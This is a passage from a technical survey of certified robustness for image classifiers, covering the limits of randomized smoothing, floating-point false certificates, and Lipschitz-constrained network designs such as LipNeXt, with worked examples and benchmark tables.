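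Suppose σ is 0.5 and there are ten test images. One classifier labels all ten correctly, each with a 90% share of the vote. Ignoring sampling error, every radius, and so the average, is 0.64. Another classifier labels four images correctly with unanimous votes from 100,000 copies, and gets the other six wrong. Its average is 0.4 × 1.91 = 0.76, so the second classifier is better by this measure despite being only 40% accurate.

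The radius formula causes this because the radius grows faster as the winning share approaches 100%. Raising the share from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds 0.38 to its radius, while raising it from 50% to 60% on a difficult image adds only 0.13. A training method can therefore raise the average radius most by increasing the winning share on images that the classifier already gets right. The average also depends on the number of noisy copies. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the radius from 1.60 to 1.91 for every image whose copies all receive the same label, even though the classifier is unchanged.

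Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the same effect. The classifier with σ = 0.5 has a higher certified accuracy than the one with σ = 1 at every radius they list up to 1.5. But its average radius, estimated from the area under the curve, is only about 0.7, compared with more than 0.8 for σ = 1. Choosing by the average would mean picking σ = 1, with 44% accuracy, over σ = 0.5, with 57%, even if no attack larger than 1 were expected.

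## Where the smoothing guarantee is weak

All the radii in the previous section are ℓ2 distances, and they become very small when we convert them into limits on the change to each pixel value. Changing all n values by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 becomes

1/√150,528 ≈ 0.0026,

or about two-thirds of a grey level. An 8-bit value can't change by less than one level, so this ℓ∞ certificate covers only the original file. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same radius gives 4.6 grey levels.

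Tests of ℓ∞ robustness often allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 grey levels. For the photograph, covering all such changes requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

### Changing the shape of the noise

A different noise distribution might suit ℓ∞ better than Gaussian noise does. For the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, the choice of noise does matter. Suppose we draw the noise for each value evenly between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving the image by δ moves the cube, and at most a share ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the new cube lies outside the old one. No class's share of the vote can change by more than this, so the winner keeps its majority as long as

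‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − ½).

This condition doesn't involve the number of pixels. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used such noise on ImageNet and certified 49% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4. Laplace noise, the previous best choice, certified 40% and 14% at the same radii.

Uniform noise from a cube works badly against ℓ∞ perturbations. When λ = 0.87, the noise has the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Brightening every value of the photograph by one grey level then leaves the old and new cubes sharing only about 10⁻¹⁴⁸ of their volume, so the vote at one image barely constrains the vote at the other. Two of the Gaussian clouds the same distance apart still overlap by 13%.

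Yang and colleagues also work out the best noise shape for images whose winning class barely has a majority. It is a cube for ℓ1 and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is a complicated polytope, but a ball does nearly as well in high dimensions, so there is little to gain over Gaussian noise.

### Noise that grows with the image

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show that no noise distribution escapes the dependence on n. They ask for noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier, whenever the winning class leads the vote by more than g. The average squared noise per pixel value must then be at least

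ε² n (1 − g) / (800 g²).

The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Let v be any change the guarantee has to cover. The noise clouds around x and x + v must give every region nearly the same probability, with a difference of at most g. Otherwise some base classifier could tell the clouds apart and break the guarantee.
2. Measure the noise along the direction of v. An interval as long as v can hold at most a share g of it, so the noise must spread over at least 1/g such intervals. Its typical size in that direction is therefore at least of order ‖v‖₂/g.
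3. Changing every value by ε gives a v of length ε√n. At least n/2 perpendicular directions allow changes of about this length.
4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared noise in these directions adds up to the order of n · ε²n/g², which is ε²n/g² per pixel value.

For the photograph, with ε equal to 8 grey levels and g = 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of at least 0.61. Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18 to give the same guarantee. The theorem therefore does not rule out noise about 30 times smaller at this image size, but its standard deviation would still have to grow in proportion to √n.

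*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that, among noise distributions that are independent and identically distributed across pixels, Gaussian noise achieves essentially the best possible dependence on the input dimension n, even for norms such as ℓ∞.

Yang and colleagues prove a broader result, which even allows the noise distribution to change from image to image. If a method uses only the probability of the winning class and remains accurate, the ℓ∞ radius it certifies can be at most of order 1/√n. Their theorem is for two classes, but it also applies to current multi-class certificates, which bound the top two classes separately.

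Their accuracy condition requires that, for any two images at least 1 apart, some base classifier still gives noticeably different votes after smoothing. They call this condition very mild, but under the ℓ∞ norm it applies even to two photographs that differ only in one pixel value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, which an image classifier does not need to tell apart.

Dropping that requirement can matter because an enlarged picture tolerates more noise, as the previous section explained. If a CIFAR-10 picture becomes seven times as wide and as high, its ℓ2 radius and √n can both grow sevenfold, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius the same. So a larger image need not have a smaller ℓ∞ radius if its important features are large. But the noise needed for 8 grey levels is far above σ = 1, where Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy had already fallen to 44%.

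### Asking the base classifier for more

These limits apply to methods that use only vote shares, so a method that uses more information about the base classifier may avoid them. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that computes many statistics of the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote under a different noise distribution.

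The second distribution can be the original noise with the longer samples removed. In the worst case for the ordinary certificate, a wrong class fills a half-space close to the image, which would also contain some of the copies with shorter noise. If the base classifier labels every copy with shorter noise correctly, this worst case is impossible, and the certified radius can be larger.

Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't suit this idea, because its samples all have nearly the same length. For the photograph with σ = 0.5, nearly all the lengths are between 193 and 195. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a distribution with the same root-mean-square length but a much wider spread. In one version that their theorem allows, 22% of the samples are shorter than half that length.

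This provably gives a radius of at least 0.02σ√n for large enough n, provided that the base classifier makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest Gaussian noise. Dividing by √n gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as the image grows. With σ = 0.5, that is 2.6 grey levels.

The condition requires the errors to have a probability of exactly zero, which no finite sample can establish, so the practical algorithm allows for sampling error. With 100,000 samples, it certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

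### Heavy noise shrinks small regions

Raising σ to obtain larger radii also changes which images the smoothed classifier gets right. Suppose class A occupies a disc of radius 1 in the plane and class B everything else. At the centre of the disc, the share of noisy copies that stay inside is

1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)).

With σ = 0.5 this share is 86% at the centre, but the smoothed classifier returns A only within 0.86 of the centre, so A's region loses about a quarter of its area. Above σ = 0.85 the share is below half even at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns A. The certified radius at the centre starts to fall well before σ reaches 0.85, as in the earlier example of a class confined to an interval.

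In higher dimensions, a ball disappears at a much lower noise level, because noise can push a point out of it in more directions. In 3,072 dimensions, even a ball of radius 10 disappears at a σ of about 0.18. Real decision regions aren't balls, and some extend indefinitely. A quarter-plane never disappears, but its corner retreats by 0.54σ along each axis, so points near the corner change class.

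*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) measured accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class, using the same σ for training and smoothing.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
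| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In one comparison at σ = 1, the smoothed classifier recognised 68% of the ships but only 22% of the cats. The mean radius over correctly classified images doesn't reveal this problem, because it keeps rising even as the classifier recognises almost no images from some classes.

Shrinking regions may not explain the whole gap. Cats and dogs look alike, and noise would make them harder for any classifier to tell apart. If the base classifier was trained without noise, another likely cause is that noisy images differ from its training data. At σ = 0.5, one such network was 98% accurate on one CIFAR-10 class and 0% accurate on more than three-quarters of the classes.

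A smoothed classifier can still misclassify every member of a class, even after training on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this with small artificial datasets. In a symmetric version, half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class A. The rest belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and 1. With σ = 1, the best possible classifier for noisy inputs predicts A between −1.085 and 1.085. For an input at 1, 51.5% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A. The same happens at −1, so it gets every B wrong, although thresholds at ±0.5 would separate the classes perfectly. With σ = 0.5, the interval ends at ±0.67, and the smoothed classifier makes no errors.

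*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the uneven accuracy as a serious fairness issue and a reason to prefer smaller values of σ. Using smaller values would mean giving up the largest certified radii.

### False certificates from rounding

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, construct a classifier for which this makes the certificate false. Its input is a single pixel value x, and it returns class 1 if the computer finds that

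(x − a) + a = x, where a = 210/255,

and class 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic, it would always return 1. On a real computer, with σ = 0.5, it returns 1 for all the noisy copies of a but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore changes its answer within a distance of 0.82. The standard procedure with 100,000 copies nevertheless certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, using a simple confidence bound. With the usual Clopper-Pearson bound, it certifies 1.9.

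Because of rounding, noisy copies of an image can contain information about the original. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, adding noise of 0.0456 to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.0456. No noise could change a pixel value of 0.82 to 0.0456, because the noise would have to be −0.7744, which has four digits. The nearest available values, −0.774 and −0.775, give 0.046 and 0.045. A classifier given 0.0456 can therefore rule out 0.82 as the original value.

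The proof of the certificate relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around neighbouring images. In floating-point arithmetic, these distributions can be almost disjoint. Voráček and Hein consider a CIFAR-10 picture in which 1,536 values, half the total, each have a 99% chance of producing a number that a neighbouring picture could also have produced. The chance that all 1,536 do so is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even 100,000 noisy copies would probably include none that the neighbouring picture could have produced.

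Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Someone could hide this classifier inside an ordinary one so that it was used only for the images an inspector was known to test. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

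One possible repair is to prove that rounding errors can't change the base classifier's answer. The errors are only about 10⁻⁸, but the Lipschitz bounds for the usual base classifiers are between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, far too large for such a proof.

Voráček and Hein instead round each noisy value to a whole grey level before the network receives it. This rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the smoothing theorem still applies. A noisy value has only a few thousand possible levels. The program calculates the probability of each level with high-precision arithmetic, then uses random integers to choose one. It never adds floating-point noise to the image, so the noisy copies carry no trace of floating-point rounding. In the one-pixel example, the corrected procedure certifies a valid radius of only 0.6.

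The repair adds almost no time if every image uses the same noise samples. It raised the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 seconds to 9.87 with shared noise, and to 31.7 with new noise for each image. Sharing the noise doesn't weaken any single certificate, but errors on different images are no longer independent.

The two procedures gave nearly the same results for ordinary trained networks. Certified accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points in one comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and by at most 1 point in another. These comparisons give no sign that rounding has inflated the published results for ordinary networks, but the usual procedure does not protect against a network built to exploit rounding.

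### Keeping noisy images in range

Noise often pushes pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, this happens to a mid-grey value 32% of the time and to a black value 52% of the time. One remedy is to clip the noisy values, replacing any below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Clipping preserves the guarantee because, like rounding, it can count as part of the base classifier.

Another remedy is to discard noisy copies that leave the valid range and count only the remaining votes, but the ordinary proof doesn't cover this. If 10% of the copies survive and 90% of those vote "cat", then only 9% of all the copies both survive and vote "cat". The proof limits how much the 9% can change as the image changes, but the 90% also depends on the survival rate, which changes with the image.

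Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that the ordinary radius remains valid if the set of allowed copies is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Pictures whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 form such a set. Almost no noisy copy of a whole picture would fall inside it, but redrawing each out-of-range value separately gives the same distribution as redrawing whole copies until one does. The theorem doesn't enlarge the radius.

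The formula can fail when the set of noisy copies the system keeps has a gap. Suppose the input is one number, σ is 1, and the system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. It gives the remaining negative copies label 0 and the positive ones label 1. For the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which the ordinary formula turns into a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the majority label changes at input 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives vote shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, which lead to the correct radius of 0.1.

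Systems that keep only confident votes can have the same problem. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier that discards a noisy copy unless the network gives some class a probability above 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, the invalid calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%. A valid one gave 32.0%, less than the 39.2% the network achieved without filtering. Among 128 pictures chosen without looking at the network's output, the researchers confirmed 12 cases where the label changed inside the claimed radius.

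### Brightness and translation

Some harmless-looking changes are very large in any pixel norm. Brightening the colour photograph by 10 grey levels changes it by 15.2 in ℓ2 norm, far more than the certified radii in the previous section. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes it by about 19 if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05.

Smoothing can cover such changes by adding noise to the transformation's settings rather than to every pixel. For brightness, we draw a single normal random number b with standard deviation s and add it to all the pixel values of a copy. After many such copies, the base classifier's most common answer is the prediction. If someone has already brightened the image by t, the total shift is t + b. The winning probability is then a smoothed function of one number, t, so the proof for pixel noise applies and the prediction holds for

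|t| < sΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With s = 0.2 and p_A = 0.99, this allows a shift of 0.47, or 119 grey levels, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 180. The shift can be this large because the guarantee covers only one direction in the space of images. It gives no protection against an adversarial example that changes the pixels independently.

The proof requires that applying two transformations in a row be equivalent to applying one whose setting is the sum of their settings. Brightness changes satisfy this until clipping destroys detail in the darkest or lightest areas. Translations by whole pixels satisfy it if the image wraps around, but an ordinary shift loses pixels at the edge. Rotation also requires interpolating between pixels, so turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 15. A valid certificate has to bound these differences as well.

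We can test every change in a small, finite set. Shifts of up to 5 pixels in each direction give 121 images, including the original. Running the base classifier on each one proves whether its answer stays the same, without smoothing or sampling error. Combining these shifts with brightness changes of up to 20 grey levels either way raises the total to 4,961, far fewer than the 100,000 copies used in a standard smoothing certificate. For continuous changes such as rotation, testing a list of angles proves nothing about the angles in between unless we can bound how much the classifier's scores change between the tested angles.

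## Networks built with a small Lipschitz constant

If a network has a known, small Lipschitz constant, one forward pass gives the margin and therefore a certified radius. This method doesn't use noise or voting, so sampling error can't make the certificate false. It is hard, though, to keep the constant small through dozens of layers without making the scores too flat to separate the classes.

### Penalties and adversarial training

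Several training methods make a network less sensitive without bounding its Lipschitz constant. A gradient penalty, for example, adds the squared slope at each training image to the loss, which favours flat scores at those images but not between them. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 0 and 1, with target scores 0 and 1. The function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) meets both targets and has a slope of zero at both inputs, so the penalty is zero, but its slope at x = 1/2 is 2.

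Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and others proposed in 2017, penalise the weights instead. For each weight matrix W, the loss includes

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero only if every singular value is 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both equal to ½, is a standard method for making a matrix orthogonal. It changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Repeating the step until it converges would take too long after every weight update, so training takes only a few steps and the norms end up close to 1, with no strict limit. If fifty layers finish with a norm of 1.05 each, the bound for the whole network is 11.5.

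Adversarial training searches within a set distance of each training image for the altered version with the highest loss, and trains the network on that version. The search is approximate, so it may find a version with a loss of 1 when the worst has a loss of 3, and the network then trains on the version with a loss of 1. As Brau and colleagues point out, the method therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low value for this bound does not prove that the worst-case loss is low.

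Adversarial training can still make networks much harder to attack. The best result that Brau and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a network whose training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained it estimated that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations. Unlike a valid certified accuracy, the 74% could also fall under a stronger attack.

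### Dividing by the norm

Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and others introduced in 2018, replaces each weight matrix W with W/‖W‖. Every linear layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the whole network has a constant of at most 1 if its activation functions do too.

The drawback of dividing by the norm is that it shrinks every singular value, including those that were already small enough. A layer with singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 ends up with 1, 0.25 and 0.125. If the difference between two classes lies along the direction with singular value 0.25 in ten such layers in a row, it shrinks to about a millionth of its size, and the margin shrinks with it.

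Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, cap the singular values at a limit and leave smaller ones unchanged. With a limit of 1, the values 4, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 1 and 0.5. Computing the singular values after every training step would be slow, so they approximate the capping with polynomials in W, which act on all the singular values at once, as the Parseval step does.

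The product of the layers' norms can greatly overestimate the network's true Lipschitz constant, so another option is to constrain the whole network instead of each layer. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Zain ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) trains networks under a condition like the one in LipSDP, the method described earlier for bounding small networks. Solving its semidefinite problem takes time proportional to the cube of the number of activations. For the outputs of ResNet50's first convolution alone, that cube is about 5 × 10¹⁷. For larger networks, the paper splits the condition into one per layer. It proves that the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, which gives the ordinary product bound again.

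### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so it preserves the length of every vector and all its singular values are 1. A chain of orthogonal layers shrinks no direction, so the product of the layers' norms is the chain's exact Lipschitz constant. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) call orthogonal matrices fundamental to 1-Lipschitz networks, which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

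An ordinary gradient step usually makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. One solution is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from it. For example, let θ have the rows (2, 1) and (2, 5).

1. Subtract the transpose. A = θ − θᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it changes only the signs.
2. The matrix exponential is exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Here A² = −I, so the terms add up to cos(1) I + sin(1) A, with the rows (0.54, −0.84) and (0.84, 0.54). This is a rotation by 1 radian, or 57.3 degrees.
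3. Alternatively, the Cayley transform is (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹. It has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53.1 degrees.

Both results are orthogonal for any θ, so gradient descent can change θ freely. If the entry 1 in A becomes a, the exponential rotates by a radians and the Cayley transform rotates by 2 arctan(a/2), which never reaches 180 degrees. More generally, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. Neither method can produce a mirror reflection, because the determinant is always 1.

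For a dense layer, the program can compute the orthogonal matrix once after training and store it. Convolutions are harder. A convolution on an image that wraps around has a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter's 2021 Cayley layer applies the Cayley transform to each of these matrices, but every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even at test time. Skew orthogonal convolutions instead apply a truncated exponential series to each input, and each extra term adds to the running time.

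BRONet, a 2025 network, builds its layers from reflection matrices of the form I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. Such a matrix reverses the directions spanned by the columns of θ and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If θ is the single column (1, 0), the matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and it reflects the plane across the vertical axis.

### Almost-orthogonal and residual layers

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid the matrix inverse and the infinite series. They divide each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. If θ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then θᵀθ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The sums are 2 and 3, so the layer divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3. The resulting matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41.

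Let W be the new weight matrix and D the diagonal matrix of the absolute row sums of θᵀθ. The norm of W cannot exceed 1 because WᵀW has the same eigenvalues as D⁻¹θᵀθ. The absolute values in each row of D⁻¹θᵀθ add up to 1, so no eigenvalue can be larger than 1. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, W is exactly orthogonal. Hu and colleagues report that these layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

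Residual connections need a different design, because adding x to the output of a block with constant 1 gives a bound of 2. The convex potential layer, or CPL, subtracts a specially scaled block:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀSθ, where S is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of θᵀSθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz for any θ and b. For a scalar input with θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. A related design, SLL, replaces ‖θ‖² with row sums like those in AOL, which avoids estimating a norm during training.

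### Activations that preserve length

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards any change in an inactive unit. The network in an earlier section computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two weight matrices that each have a norm of √2. If both matrices must have a norm of 1, the same network computes |x|/2, and every certified radius is half as large as it could be.

Adding units doesn't solve this problem. Brau and colleagues report that Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse showed in 2019 that a stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can't represent the absolute value function with its full slope of 1 or −1. For the output to change as much as the input, every layer must preserve the length of the change. A ReLU layer does this only if every unit whose input changes is active. If this holds for every x in a range, those units stay active throughout the range, so the network computes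 a straight line there.

The same researchers proposed GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the numbers in each group. Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so it preserves the length of small changes to them. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting turns them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1.

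A network with a constant of at most 1 would be of little use if it could represent only a few such functions. Brau and colleagues give a condition, a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, under which a family of functions with constant L can approximate every function with constant L on a closed, bounded set. It has two parts:

- For any two functions in the family, the family also contains their pointwise maximum and minimum.
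- For any two inputs and any two target values that the constant allows, some function in the family takes those values at those inputs.

Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks meet this condition. Their proof uses the ℓ∞ norm, and the result doesn't directly apply to the ℓ2 norm used in most certificates. In 2025, Davide Murari and others proved that residual networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every function with a constant of 1, even if they use ReLU. This is consistent with the earlier result because the residual connection carries the part of the change that ReLU would discard, as in the layer above that computes −|x|.

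Both theorems cover networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no proof for several outputs. A classifier could use a separate network for each class, but the denominator of the certificate would then be 2L, as it is for smoothed scores, instead of √2 L.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

Building the network from these layers sets its Lipschitz constant but not its margins. Certifying a radius ε requires a margin greater than √2 Lε, which is about 0.354 for L = 1 and ε = 0.25.

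A simple way to encourage such margins is to subtract √2 Lε from the correct class's score during training and then apply cross-entropy, so that the loss treats an image as correctly classified only if the correct class leads by at least that much. Dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax changes how hard training pushes for larger margins. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but reduces ordinary accuracy more.

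GloRo, a 2021 method by Klas Leino and others, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius to certify. Suppose L = 1, "cat" scores 0.9 and "dog" scores 0.4. With ε = 0.25, the extra class scores 0.754, so "cat" wins and the prediction is certified. With ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 1.107 and wins, so the prediction isn't certified. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one, so the network is trained for accuracy and certification together.

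The later EMMA loss adjusts the required margin for each image according to which competing class is closest, instead of requiring the same margin over every class. BRONet's loss reduces the reward for enlarging margins that are already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for images that aren't yet certified.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt's weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training, apart from small numerical errors. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that would make the matrix non-orthogonal. The rest gives a skew-symmetric matrix A, and the optimiser multiplies the current weights by exp(A). Because exp(A) is a rotation, the product is still orthogonal.

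Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but a few terms of the series are usually enough because each training step is small. In two dimensions, replacing a rotation by 0.03 radians with I + A + A²/2 lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such steps could lengthen a vector by 0.1%. Hu and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of each matrix after each pass through the data and reset them all to 1. They also average the steps in a way that preserves orthogonality. Leaving out either measure reduced certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 by about a percentage point.

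This method works on ordinary matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for the kernels of a convolution. LipNeXt instead shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Shifts only move numbers around, so they preserve length. Without the shifts, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network couldn't combine information from different parts of the picture. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%.

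Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof has a gap. It relies on the weights adding up to 1 or −1 and their squares adding up to 1, but the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also satisfies both conditions. This kernel preserves distances on an image three pixels long, so the theorem needs a limit on the kernel's size.

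For kernels less than half as wide as the image, the claim is correct. A linear layer that preserves distances also keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular. In one dimension, suppose the kernel has more than one nonzero weight. Take two images with one bright pixel each, placed so that the two resulting copies of the kernel overlap only where the last nonzero weight of one meets the first nonzero weight of the other. The images are perpendicular, but the outputs aren't, because their inner product is the product of those two weights, which isn't zero. So a kernel that preserves distances can have only one nonzero weight. The gap doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the easy half of the theorem, that shifts preserve length.

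The activation function takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, so its slope on each channel is 1 or −1, except at 0. At the end, the network replaces each channel with its ℓ2 norm over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, with training radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. Each pair in the table gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The radius 0.14 is 36/255. The generated pictures come from a diffusion model.

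| Network | Weights | Generated pictures | Network for radius 0.14 | Network for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0%, 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
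| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At a radius of 0.14, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier network trained without generated pictures. Its lead over BRONet trained with generated pictures is only 0.5 points, although LipNeXt has 23 times as many weights. Its lead in ordinary accuracy is clearer, at 4.7 points.

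The 8-point gain at a radius of 1 is measured against one earlier network, LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller, so the table can't separate the effect of the new design from that of size. A comparison on CIFAR-10 between networks of similar size, without generated pictures, suggests that the design helps most at larger radii. At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt with 64 million weights certified 71.2%, and BRONet with 68 million certified 70.6%. At a radius of 0.42, LipNeXt certified 45.9% and BRONet 42.5%.

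LipNeXt's main advantage may be that it can be made larger. LiResNet estimates the norm of each block during training, and Hu and colleagues found that this sometimes caused numerical overflow in a fast 16-bit format. BRONet's Fourier transforms use complex numbers, which also prevent it from making full use of low-precision hardware. LipNeXt needs neither norm estimates nor complex numbers. The version with 2 billion weights took 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet, adjusted to a machine with eight H100 processors, while BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million weights.

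Certified accuracy kept rising as the network got wider. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1, it was 22.9% with a width of 1,024 channels, 26.2% with 2,048 and 30.0% with 4,096. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, so each fourfold increase in size added 3 to 4 points. Making the network deeper helped less, and going from 64 layers to 128 at a fixed width left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

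On a small dataset, a larger network needs more data as well. On CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, quadrupling LipNeXt's weights raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but reduced its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated pictures, a version with 512 million weights reached 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Its accuracy is close to that of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 no longer lowers ordinary accuracy much on that dataset, though it still lowers it a lot on ImageNet.

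### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images at a radius of 1. Both smoothing rows repeat results from an earlier section and use σ = 0.5.

| System | Weights | Accuracy | Certified at 1 | Passes per image | Chance of a false certificate from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | none |
| ResNet50 trained on noisy images | 26 million | 57% | 37% | 100,000 | up to 0.1% |
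| Diffusion denoiser with BEiT | 857 million | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 | up to 0.1% |

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, tested a similar system with a diffusion denoiser and certified 51.55% of images at this radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues got lower results at a radius of 0.5, so these figures may be about 13 points too high, though smoothing would still be far ahead.

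Extra training data may account for part of the difference. LipNeXt was trained only on the ImageNet training set, while the denoiser and BEiT are ready-made and may have been trained on other images. The ResNet50 is a fairer comparison because it was also trained only on that set. Its certified accuracy is still about 15 points higher than LipNeXt's, with about one-eightieth of the weights, and the gap is much larger than sampling error would explain.

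Certifying an image with a Lipschitz network is much faster than with smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Delattre and colleagues certified images with a small Lipschitz network in 0.004 seconds each, compared with 0.9 seconds when they smoothed the same network. Their denoiser system took about 6.5 seconds per ImageNet image on one V100 processor, using 10,000 noisy copies.

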